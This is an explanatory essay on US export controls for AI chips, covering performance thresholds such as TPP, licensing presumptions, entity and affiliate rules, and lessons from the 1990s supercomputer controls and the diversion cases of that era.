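# Banning Chip Sales by Performance, Whatever the Buyer's Stated Purpose: The Argument and Its Alternatives

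## How export controls on chips work

Export controls are rules that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States this permission is a licence, which for most goods with civilian uses comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS also writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sales to China of the most powerful chips used in artificial intelligence (AI). Whether a chip needs a licence under that rule depends on its technical specifications and destination, not on what the buyer means to do with it.

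### Why AI chips are dual-use

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) defines dual-use items as those with both commercial and military uses. AI chips are an extreme case. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and which are good at multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An AI model needs that arithmetic whether it translates letters, reads X-rays or picks out targets in drone footage, so the hardware is the same for civilian and military purposes. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, quotes the military uses that worry BIS, including automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyber attacks. The consultancy KPMG, in a summary of the 2022 rule, adds weapons design and the surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities.

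These chips are used in two stages. In the first, training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text or images and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until its predictions improve. Training a large model can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Each chip does a share of the work and must constantly exchange results with the others, so training speed depends on both how fast the chips calculate and how fast the links between them are.

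Inference means running the finished model. A language model generates its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory) usually limits speed. Training and inference overlap more than they once did because some newer training methods have a model generate many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and learn from the successful ones. BIS designed the controls mainly with training in mind; CSET describes their aim as denying China the chips needed to train the most advanced models.

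### The item, the use and the user

An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, what it will be used for, or who will receive it. Suppose an American distributor has an order for 500 of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The buyer, a company in Shanghai, says it will use the chips to analyse medical scans.

The distributor first checks the chip against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue that gives each controlled good a code and a technical description. AI chips have the code 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry in full. Its upper tier covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with some less powerful chips that have a lot of computing power for their area. The A100 has a TPP of about 4,992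 and is going to China, so the distributor needs a licence regardless of the medical scans. This is a list-based control, and an official needs to know the chip's specifications and destination to apply it.

Even if the order is for a weaker chip outside the entry, the sale may need a licence because of the end use. Part 744 of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), has separate sections on military uses, military-intelligence uses and supercomputers. A supercomputer, in the definition KPMG reproduces, is a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (100 million billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large lecture hall. If the distributor knows that the Shanghai company is building such a machine, many chips far less powerful than the A100 also need a licence.

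A seller's liability then depends on what counts as "knowledge". The definition, which Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, reproduces in its guidance to staff, covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot avoid liability simply by not asking. But a seller who asks and receives a plausible lie may well have no "knowledge" in this sense, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the standard limits firms' liability for the end use of their exports.

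The buyer's identity can also trigger the licence requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. A typical entry, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), gives a name, aliases and addresses, and requires a licence "for all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). If the Shanghai company had an entry of that kind, the distributor would need a licence to send it even an ordinary desktop computer. BIS keeps another list for military end users. At one time, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS waived the licence requirement for dual-use sales to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes, so a declared civilian use could exempt a sale to a military buyer. The first Trump administration tightened this policy.

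End-user controls depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updating its list as companies change. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, was on the Entity List when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS did not list Honor, and that Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers. Partly to avoid having to list companies one by one, BIS added a broader test for AI chips in November 2023, based on where a company has its headquarters. If a company headquartered in Shanghai orders A100s through a German subsidiary, the chips still need a licence. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, May 2026) confirmed that this remains so.

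### What a "ban" is

When a chip export requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one, and the decision depends on the licensing policy that BIS attaches to the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under a presumption of approval, they approve it unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its facts, with no presumption either way.

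In examples applying the October 2023 rules, CSET expected BIS to refuse a licence for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, if the buyer was in China or was a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. It expected BIS to approve a licence for the same chip if the buyer was a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

Some sales avoid the full procedure through a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. One of these, Notified Advanced Computing, covers certain weaker data-centre chips and powerful chips meant for other markets, such as gaming. The exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before a shipment to China, and BIS can object.

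When journalists and politicians speak of a "ban" on chip sales to China, they usually mean a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. BIS can still grant a licence in a particular case, and it can replace the presumption by publishing a new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual duty to give notice and invite comment first.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, effective on the day it was published. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the A100 and Nvidia's H200, the best-known chip in the class. The distributor's order qualifies for case-by-case review if the chips ship from the United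 States and the distributor makes the required certifications about supply, testing and the buyer's security. If the same chips ship from a warehouse in Singapore, the presumption of denial still applies. The presumption also applies to the order from the German subsidiary, which CSET in 2023 would have expected BIS to judge case by case. *Regional stability*, the relevant section of the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, still contained these rules in June 2026.

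A list-based control determines whether an exporter must apply for a license, whatever purpose the buyer declares. But when officials review an application on its facts, they consider the buyer's account of itself, including that purpose, as evidence and must decide how much of it to believe.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the advanced ones, so a control that stopped at the American border would miss most of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists how goods abroad come under US rules. American-made goods stay under them wherever they go. For most destinations, a foreign product comes under them if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The most important provision for AI chips is the foreign direct product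 rule, whose coverage depends on how a factory made the chip.

The version for advanced computing has two main conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is the product of such technology. American firms supply equipment that every advanced factory needs for several steps of chipmaking, so in practice this condition excludes very little. Second, the chip must meet the description in 3A090 or a related entry. The 2022 rule covered only goods bound for China, but the current text covers any destination. A Taiwanese company that sells a Taiwanese-made chip of this class to a buyer in Shanghai therefore needs a licence from Washington.

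The same rule also applies to Chinese firms that design their own AI chips and want a foreign factory to make them. CSET explained in 2023 that factories could not work out a chip's TPP from the design files, so applying the seemingly objective performance threshold depended mainly on what the customer told them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof. A factory that makes a chip with an advanced process must now presume that the chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090, unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for its performance or the factory or an approved packaging company can show that it has too few transistors. BIS specifies that the end user's word is not sufficient.

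### Countries of concern

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The strictest treatment of AI chips applies to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. The law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* lists Afghanistan, China, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela among the embargoed countries. The 2022 rule applied only to China and Macau. A year later BIS extended it to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Many of these were not under an embargo, and BIS included them largely because it feared that chips would pass through them to China. BIS normally approved sales to buyers there without a parent company in China or another embargoed country.

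Countries join or leave D:5 because of decisions about arms sales, which may have nothing to do with computing. The White House lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) removed the country from the group the following February. The published regulations also still contain a licence requirement for every country, which comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements.

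### Total processing performance

TPP is the number of operations that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the figures that it multiplies. The official formula starts from the multiply-accumulate, a single step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

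The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. The result is 2 × 156 × 16, or 312 × 16, which equals 4,992. The threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which the A100 exceeds by 4 per cent.

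Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The A100, for example, manages about 624 trillion at 8 bits, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for grids with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS excludes those speeds. A manufacturer cannot get under the threshold by dividing a processor into smaller pieces, because the calculation adds up all the processors in a package or, as CSET points out, on a circuit board.

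The result is a theoretical maximum, and it omits much of what makes a chip useful. It does not include memory bandwidth, so two chips with the same TPP can run a trained model at very different speeds. It also omits the links between boards, on which large training runs depend, and the quality of the chip's software. *Measuring NPU Performance*, by the chip designer Expedera, argues that software and a chip's fit to a particular model are often more important than its operations count. Expedera sells processors for small devices and has an interest in saying so, but a data-centre chip also falls well short of its rated maximum if its software is poor.

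The most important factor that 3A090 leaves out may be quantity. A thousand data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,500 each have, on paper, the computing power of 300 A100s, but none of them meets the description in 3A090. BIS requires a total only for chips that do meet it. A licence applicant must then state the combined TPP of the order and attach a purchase order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity stated on it.

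3A090 does not cover a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) under 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, which officials can check against its features and advertising. This test concerns the maker's purpose, not the buyer's. The buyer's intentions don't affect TPP either, so an A100 has a TPP of 4,992 whether it is in a Shanghai hospital or a weapons laboratory. A bright-line threshold is a fixed, measurable limit that decides how a sale is treated without any judgement about intentions. Its supporters regard this as its main merit, because a government can measure a chip far more easily than it can verify a buyer's promise. Critics reply that such a limit also stops the sale to the hospital, and the seller loses a customer who meant no harm.

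## Supercomputer controls in the 1990s: an earlier performance threshold

The United States had based export controls on computing power before the 2022 rule. In the 1990s the Commerce Department limited the speed of the computers that firms could sell to Russia, China and dozens of other countries without a licence. From 1996 to 2000 the limit for those countries was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones, and for the first two years the department let sellers decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. The episode is therefore a fairly direct test of end-use assurances, which are statements by buyers and exporters about who will use an item and how.

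### CoCom and the MTOPS measure

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in 1950. Its members, who eventually included most of NATO, Japan and Australia, agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. They dissolved CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but no member can veto another's sales.

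In the early 1990s the allies began to rate computers by composite theoretical performance, which they counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor the rating was:

MTOPS = (millions of operations per second) × (1/3 + bit length/96)

The bracket comes to 1 for 64-bit numbers and two-thirds for 32-bit numbers. Using longer numbers therefore raised a machine's rating, as it does under total processing performance (TPP), though TPP rises more steeply with length. If a machine had several processors, the formula added a reduced amount for each extra one. The result was a theoretical maximum. *Export Controls* (1998), from what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cautions that it did not show how fast a given machine would run a given program. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and followed these controls closely.

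The performance thresholds quickly became outdated. In 1993, a computer counted as high-performance at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of American technology. By 1998, GAO rated an ordinary PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS.

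### Two limits for the same country

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Firms could sell any computer without a licence to the 28 countries in tier 1, mostly in Western Europe. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to the 106 countries in tier 2, and tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, was under a virtual embargo. Tier 3 held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Firms could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries without a licence, but the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for buyers involved in military work or weapons proliferation. A firm could ship a 4,000-MTOPS computer to a Russian oil company without a licence, but needed one to send the same computer to a Russian weapons laboratory.

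The administration relied heavily on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues, commissioned from Stanford University by the Commerce and Defense departments. Goodman and his colleagues argued that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They reasoned that customers replace a model about two years after its launch, and the maker may then lose track of the old machines. GAO found no empirical evidence for this argument and no estimate of what better tracking would cost. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if machines twice as fast were already impossible to control.

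The new system moved much of the work from government to sellers. Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters had to screen their own customers, but GAO observed that telling a civilian buyer from a military one in China could require information only the government had. Exporters' reports of who received the machines were patchy, and one company recorded the end use of several computers as "resale".

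Enforcement also became harder. The House Select Committee pointed out that before 1996 a shipment without a licence was itself evidence of a violation, except for sales to Japan. Afterwards, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was doing military or proliferation work. Sales to China of machines between the two limits grew from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997, and exporters planned another 434 for the first nine months of 1998.

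### Machines in weapons laboratories

In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centres for designing nuclear warheads. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that they were for environmental research. Each could perform more than 4 billion operations a second, which put it between the two limits, so whether the sale was legal depended on who the buyer was.

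The laboratory's weapons work was no secret. The Wisconsin Project's *Rein In Technology Exports*, an opinion article by a group that campaigns against weapons proliferation, cites a 1995 Commerce Department guide that listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the White House refused Hewlett Packard and IBM licences for similar orders from the same laboratory at about the time of the sale. Silicon Graphics made its sale without applying for a licence. It pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to a criminal fine of $1 million, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. It also paid $182,000 to settle civil charges, some of them about other exports.

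IBM's Russian subsidiary knew that the computers it sold in September 1996 were going to Arzamas-16, the other main warhead laboratory, according to the Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). The two were in talks in early 1995, and IBM applied for a licence in February 1996. While the application was pending, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent, and arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar system working in Japan. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two high-speed switches to link them. The equipment left the Netherlands by truck in early October, about two weeks before the Commerce Department turned down the original application. An IBM employee helped to install it in November, and a seventeenth computer followed in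 February 1997.

The subsidiary told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers cited in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). It pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum penalties, $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil fines. Russia refused to return the 16 machines and claimed not to know where the seventeenth was, the Arms Control Association (1998) reported. The US and Russian governments later agreed to move the 16 to a civilian computing centre, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

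The IBM case is weaker evidence against trusting buyers than it may look, because the subsidiary knew its customer and broke the law anyway. A single limit for all Russian buyers would not have stopped a seller willing to break the law. If the limit was low enough to cover the machines, it would only have made the oil field story useless.

The buyer's side gave the false assurances about the Sun Microsystems computer that reached a Chinese military institute. A Hong Kong reseller, Automated Systems, sold the machine to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996. It changed hands before delivery and arrived at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that it understood this to be a teaching institute under the Ministry of Education. According to the House Select Committee, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute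 had military ties. It then told the American embassy that the institute did not exist, that the end-use statements were fictitious, and that the real buyer was a company called Yuanwang, reportedly part of the state commission for defence industry. The ministry also said that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties.

The computer returned to the United States in November 1997. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) treats the institute as real and describes its courses in missile and rocket technology. Sun paid $269,000 to settle charges over this sale, as well as an export of two servers to the Egyptian army, breaches of licence conditions and several paperwork offences. One charge was that Sun had altered an end-user certificate and handed over the falsified version in response to a subpoena.

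William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the Sun episode "shows that the system works", because existing safeguards had caught the diversion. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials found the machine only after congressional committees asked them to investigate, which, if true, would mean the routine safeguards deserve little of the credit.

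### The 1998 defence act: notices and visits

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian. Commerce and four other agencies had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

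GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first 13 months. Exporters proposed 938 sales, most of them to tier 3 buyers they believed were civilian, and the agencies objected to 101, or about one in nine. The government approved 16 of the resulting licence applications, denied six, and returned the other 79 without action. In practice, this blocked those 79 sales too, although some exporters then offered the customer a machine just under 2,000 MTOPS.

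Many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which officials at the arms control agency believed to be close to the armed forces. An objection does not prove that a buyer was military, and some objections to Indian buyers followed from sanctions over India's 1998 nuclear tests. Still, the government found reason to stop many sales that exporters were ready to make.

Reviewers also assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it, as the Defense Department admitted in a November 1998 study quoted by the House Select Committee. A newly created front company would therefore pass.

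The act also required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. In the first year, exporters reported 390 such machines, and GAO found that officials had visited 104 of them. They had visited 21 of the 33 in Russia and 20 of the 29 in India, but only one of the 191 in China.

China had refused all visits until June 1998, on grounds of sovereignty, and would not admit inspectors to the 105 computers that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the new arrangement required. Visits were restricted even for computers with a certificate. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, lists China's terms: American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any inspection, American diplomats could attend only if invited, and no visit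 could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

All 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. But a visit mainly established where a computer was. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that buyers could easily conceal how they used a computer, and that the inspectors had no computer training. Experts could examine a machine's internal records, but this would be costly and intrusive. One inquiry, still open in 1999, had found that a distributor had apparently resold two computers to a military buyer.

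The Commerce Department complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, and predicted that the visits would become impossible as fast computers grew cheaper and more numerous. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis to support this and could not name a check it had missed as a result.

These figures do not show how many civilian assurances were false. Few diversions are known among the hundreds of sales, but 190 of the 191 machines in China had not been inspected, so the known cases are a poor guide to the actual number.

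### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

While Congress was adding checks, the White House kept raising the limits for tier 3.

| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

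The military limits of 1999 and February 2000 were to take effect six months after they were announced. In August 2000 the administration stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers, though a buyer in a nuclear, chemical or missile programme still needed a licence for any computer. The change removed much of the sellers' need to judge their customers by letting armies buy computers that only civilians could buy before.

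When GAO published *Export Controls* in 2002, the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993. The official reason was that faster computers had become too common to control. Technical progress does explain much of the rise, but the last increase came before computers that fast were common. It followed a letter from an industry coalition, and the president's report to Congress predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors and performance approaching 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies in 2002 and found that only Unisys was making such a server.

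The administration also never settled what the limit was meant to prevent. Johnson told the Senate that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which Russian or Chinese military buyers could by then get without a licence. Submarine design needed about 21,000 MTOPS and some sonar processing needed 120,000, so there was no obvious place to set the limit. A performance limit spares officials from judging each buyer, but someone still has to judge which uses matter and how much computing they need.

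### Why clusters defeated the measure

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on parts of the same problem. The rules rated each exported machine separately and did not limit how many slower machines a buyer could acquire and connect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. One Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Software to run a cluster was free on the internet, and a civilian buyer in China or Russia could import single processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence.

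Clusters were the best substitute for a single supercomputer on problems that split easily into pieces that hardly need to communicate. On other problems, the processors spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. In the mid-1990s the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, estimated that linked machines totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS could roughly match a single 20,000-MTOPS computer on a narrow set of problems, after six months to a year of programming. Los Alamos scientists told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run.

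Government agencies disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department held that it had made controls on fast computers ineffective, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone machine. On either view, a high MTOPS rating no longer identified the buyers with the most computing power.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The formula starts with how many trillion operations per second a computer can perform on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies that figure by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine with other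 processors at 2.5 trillion. The weighting let BIS allow faster mass-market hardware while holding custom-built machines to a tighter limit. But the formula generally combined processors only if they shared memory or used specially designed connecting hardware, so it still did not cover clusters on an ordinary network.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

A fixed limit on AI chips will also become outdated, though perhaps not in the same way. The MTOPS limits became outdated quickly because supercomputers and office PCs increasingly used the same processors, and each new generation of PCs brought ordinary products closer to the threshold. Data-centre AI chips have no consumer market of that size, although gaming cards are closely related to them. A government can therefore keep the limit unchanged for longer without restricting household goods, while the gap between the permitted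 chips and the best ones widens.

Supply was also concentrated to some degree in the 1990s, although today's concentration of suppliers is often given as a reason why chip controls should work better now. GAO found in 1998 that American companies dominated the world market for fast computers, that only three Japanese firms competed with them globally, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The supply of processors and parts was much less concentrated. Chinese companies built about 60 per cent of the 4.5 million small computers sold in China in 1998, mostly around imported American processors.

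TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, so the bottleneck is the chip itself. The current rule also sets its threshold for the chip, while the strictest limits of the 1990s applied to the assembled computer. A buyer today can still connect many chips that fall below the threshold but, unlike a buyer in the 1990s, cannot freely import the best processors and assemble them at home.

The problem with buyers' assurances depends less on the hardware. A weapons laboratory that expects a refusal has good reason to buy through an intermediary, and a seller that asks too many questions may lose the order. Inspectors can visit only if the buyer's government consents, and checking how AI chips are used is at least as hard as it was for the old supercomputers. Inspectors in 1998 were already told to ask who could use a computer remotely, which matters more now that companies rent out AI chips by the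 hour to customers in other countries.

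## The October 2022 rule and the case for ignoring stated purpose

Until the second half of 2022, an American company could sell its best AI chips to most buyers in China without a licence. The exceptions were companies on the Entity List and buyers the seller knew to be military. Both controls work only if someone identifies the buyers they cover. The October 2022 rule removed that need for the most powerful chips by requiring a licence for sales to any buyer in China.

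### Entity listings and the military end-use rule

BIS created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it to other threats. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote. The committee must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is or may become involved in activities contrary to American interests. This means someone has to gather evidence about each company before it can be listed.

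Until 2025 a listing applied only to the named company and any part of it that was not legally distinct, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). This included a branch office that used another name, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary. A listed firm could set up a new company and order through it until BIS found out and listed that one too. BIS admitted that it had spent substantial effort on these follow-up listings.

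A listed buyer can also order through firms it does not own. For its report *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese government and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The records ran from 2019 to 2025, and WireScreen traced 374 supplier firms. Some were long-established distributors. Others had a single employee and did nothing but bid on orders from one buyer on the Entity List, and some switched from trading food to distributing GPUs in a day.

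The military end-use rule has a different weakness, which is that it depends on what the seller knows. It requires a licence for many dual-use goods if the seller knows they are for a Chinese military user, but a chipmaker that sells to a distributor may not know who the final user is. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. CSET noted that these companies may not have known where their products were going, in which case they had no "knowledge" in the legal sense and broke no rule.

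### The Affiliates Rule

At the end of September 2025, BIS tried to close the subsidiary gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm in which one listed company holds 30 per cent and another holds 25 per cent. BIS applied the same ownership test to its list of military end users.

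The ownership test is itself a bright line, so a listed company can stay under it by holding 49 per cent of a buyer. BIS responded by warning that a large minority stake or shared board members are red flags that the seller must look into. A shell company that belongs on paper to a private individual also passes the test.

The rule also moved work from the government to sellers. They could no longer just search a list of names. They had to find out who owned their customers, in a country where ownership records are often hard to get. BIS could hold them liable even for mistakes they did not know about. A seller that could not establish the ownership share had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception.

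The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and estimated that this would save 245 licence applications. Just before the suspension was due to end, BIS moved the end date to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In December 2026 the old standard therefore still applies, and BIS must list a legally distinct subsidiary by name.

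Neither notice gave a security reason for the delay. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce. On 9 November, China made matching two-month extensions to its suspensions of its own export controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and of measures against 11 American entities, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The US suspension matters more for chips below the threshold than for the most powerful AI chips. Below the threshold, the buyer's name may be the only thing that triggers a licence requirement, whereas a company headquartered in China needs a licence for the most powerful chips whoever owns it.

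### What the October 2022 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* on 7 October 2022, and its chip controls took effect two weeks later. The rule created the entry 3A090. At first, the entry covered a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on the performance formula now called TPP and had a total transfer rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. That total included all connections in both directions, except those to ordinary working memory.

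For both figures, sellers had to use the highest value that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so anyone with the sales literature could classify a chip. The A100 met both conditions, but it only just met the one on transfer rate, because Nvidia rates its links to other GPUs at 600 gigabytes per second. Such links matter most in training. The entry didn't cover a chip that missed either condition, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition a year later.

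BIS reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a presumption of denial, and expected the new requirements to bring in about 1,600 applications a year.

The rule also created the end-use control on supercomputers, which applied to many chips too weak to fall under 3A090 if the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China or help to design, run or repair one. No licence exceptions applied, and BIS again presumed denial. The control partly addressed the clusters that had defeated the controls of the 1990s, since it covered large systems built from weak parts. But, like older controls, it depended on what the seller knew. BIS expected it to produce only five more applications a year, perhaps because the chip entry already covered the most suitable parts, and perhaps because few sellers would know they were supplying a supercomputer.

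In the same rule, BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres. It extended the licence requirement to many products that foreign factories make for these organisations with American technology, because many supercomputer parts come from outside the United States.

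In its published reasons for the rule, BIS cited particular uses of advanced computing. It wrote that China was using it to design weapons, conduct surveillance, speed up military decisions and logistics, and improve autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming. One example was the National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The university had built two supercomputers with American processors, and BIS believed they were used for nuclear weapons work.

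BIS came closest to explaining why it would disregard stated purposes when discussing another part of the rule, which restricts Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Earlier restrictions of this kind generally applied only if the American knew that the work served a weapons programme. BIS said that military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces, had made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". BIS therefore required a licence for such help even if the American could not determine the end use.

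### The diversion argument

Supporters of the chip threshold make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The diversion argument is that a buyer's promise of civilian use would be a good reason to approve a sale if officials could rely on it, but that they can't.

One reason to ignore a buyer's stated purpose is that a hospital's chips could also run a targeting model, so the order does not show what the buyer intends. After delivery, the owner can load different software without anyone outside the data centre noticing. Unlike a missile part, the chip does not have to move or change its appearance to be put to a new use.

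American officials can inspect how a Chinese buyer uses its chips only with the Chinese government's consent. On the same day as the chip controls, BIS changed its procedure for companies that it cannot check. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's client note, BIS could now move such a company to the Entity List if its government showed a "sustained lack of cooperation" with end-use checks. This gives Beijing a reason to admit inspectors, but they can still establish a computer's location much more reliably than its use, a problem already apparent in the 1990s.

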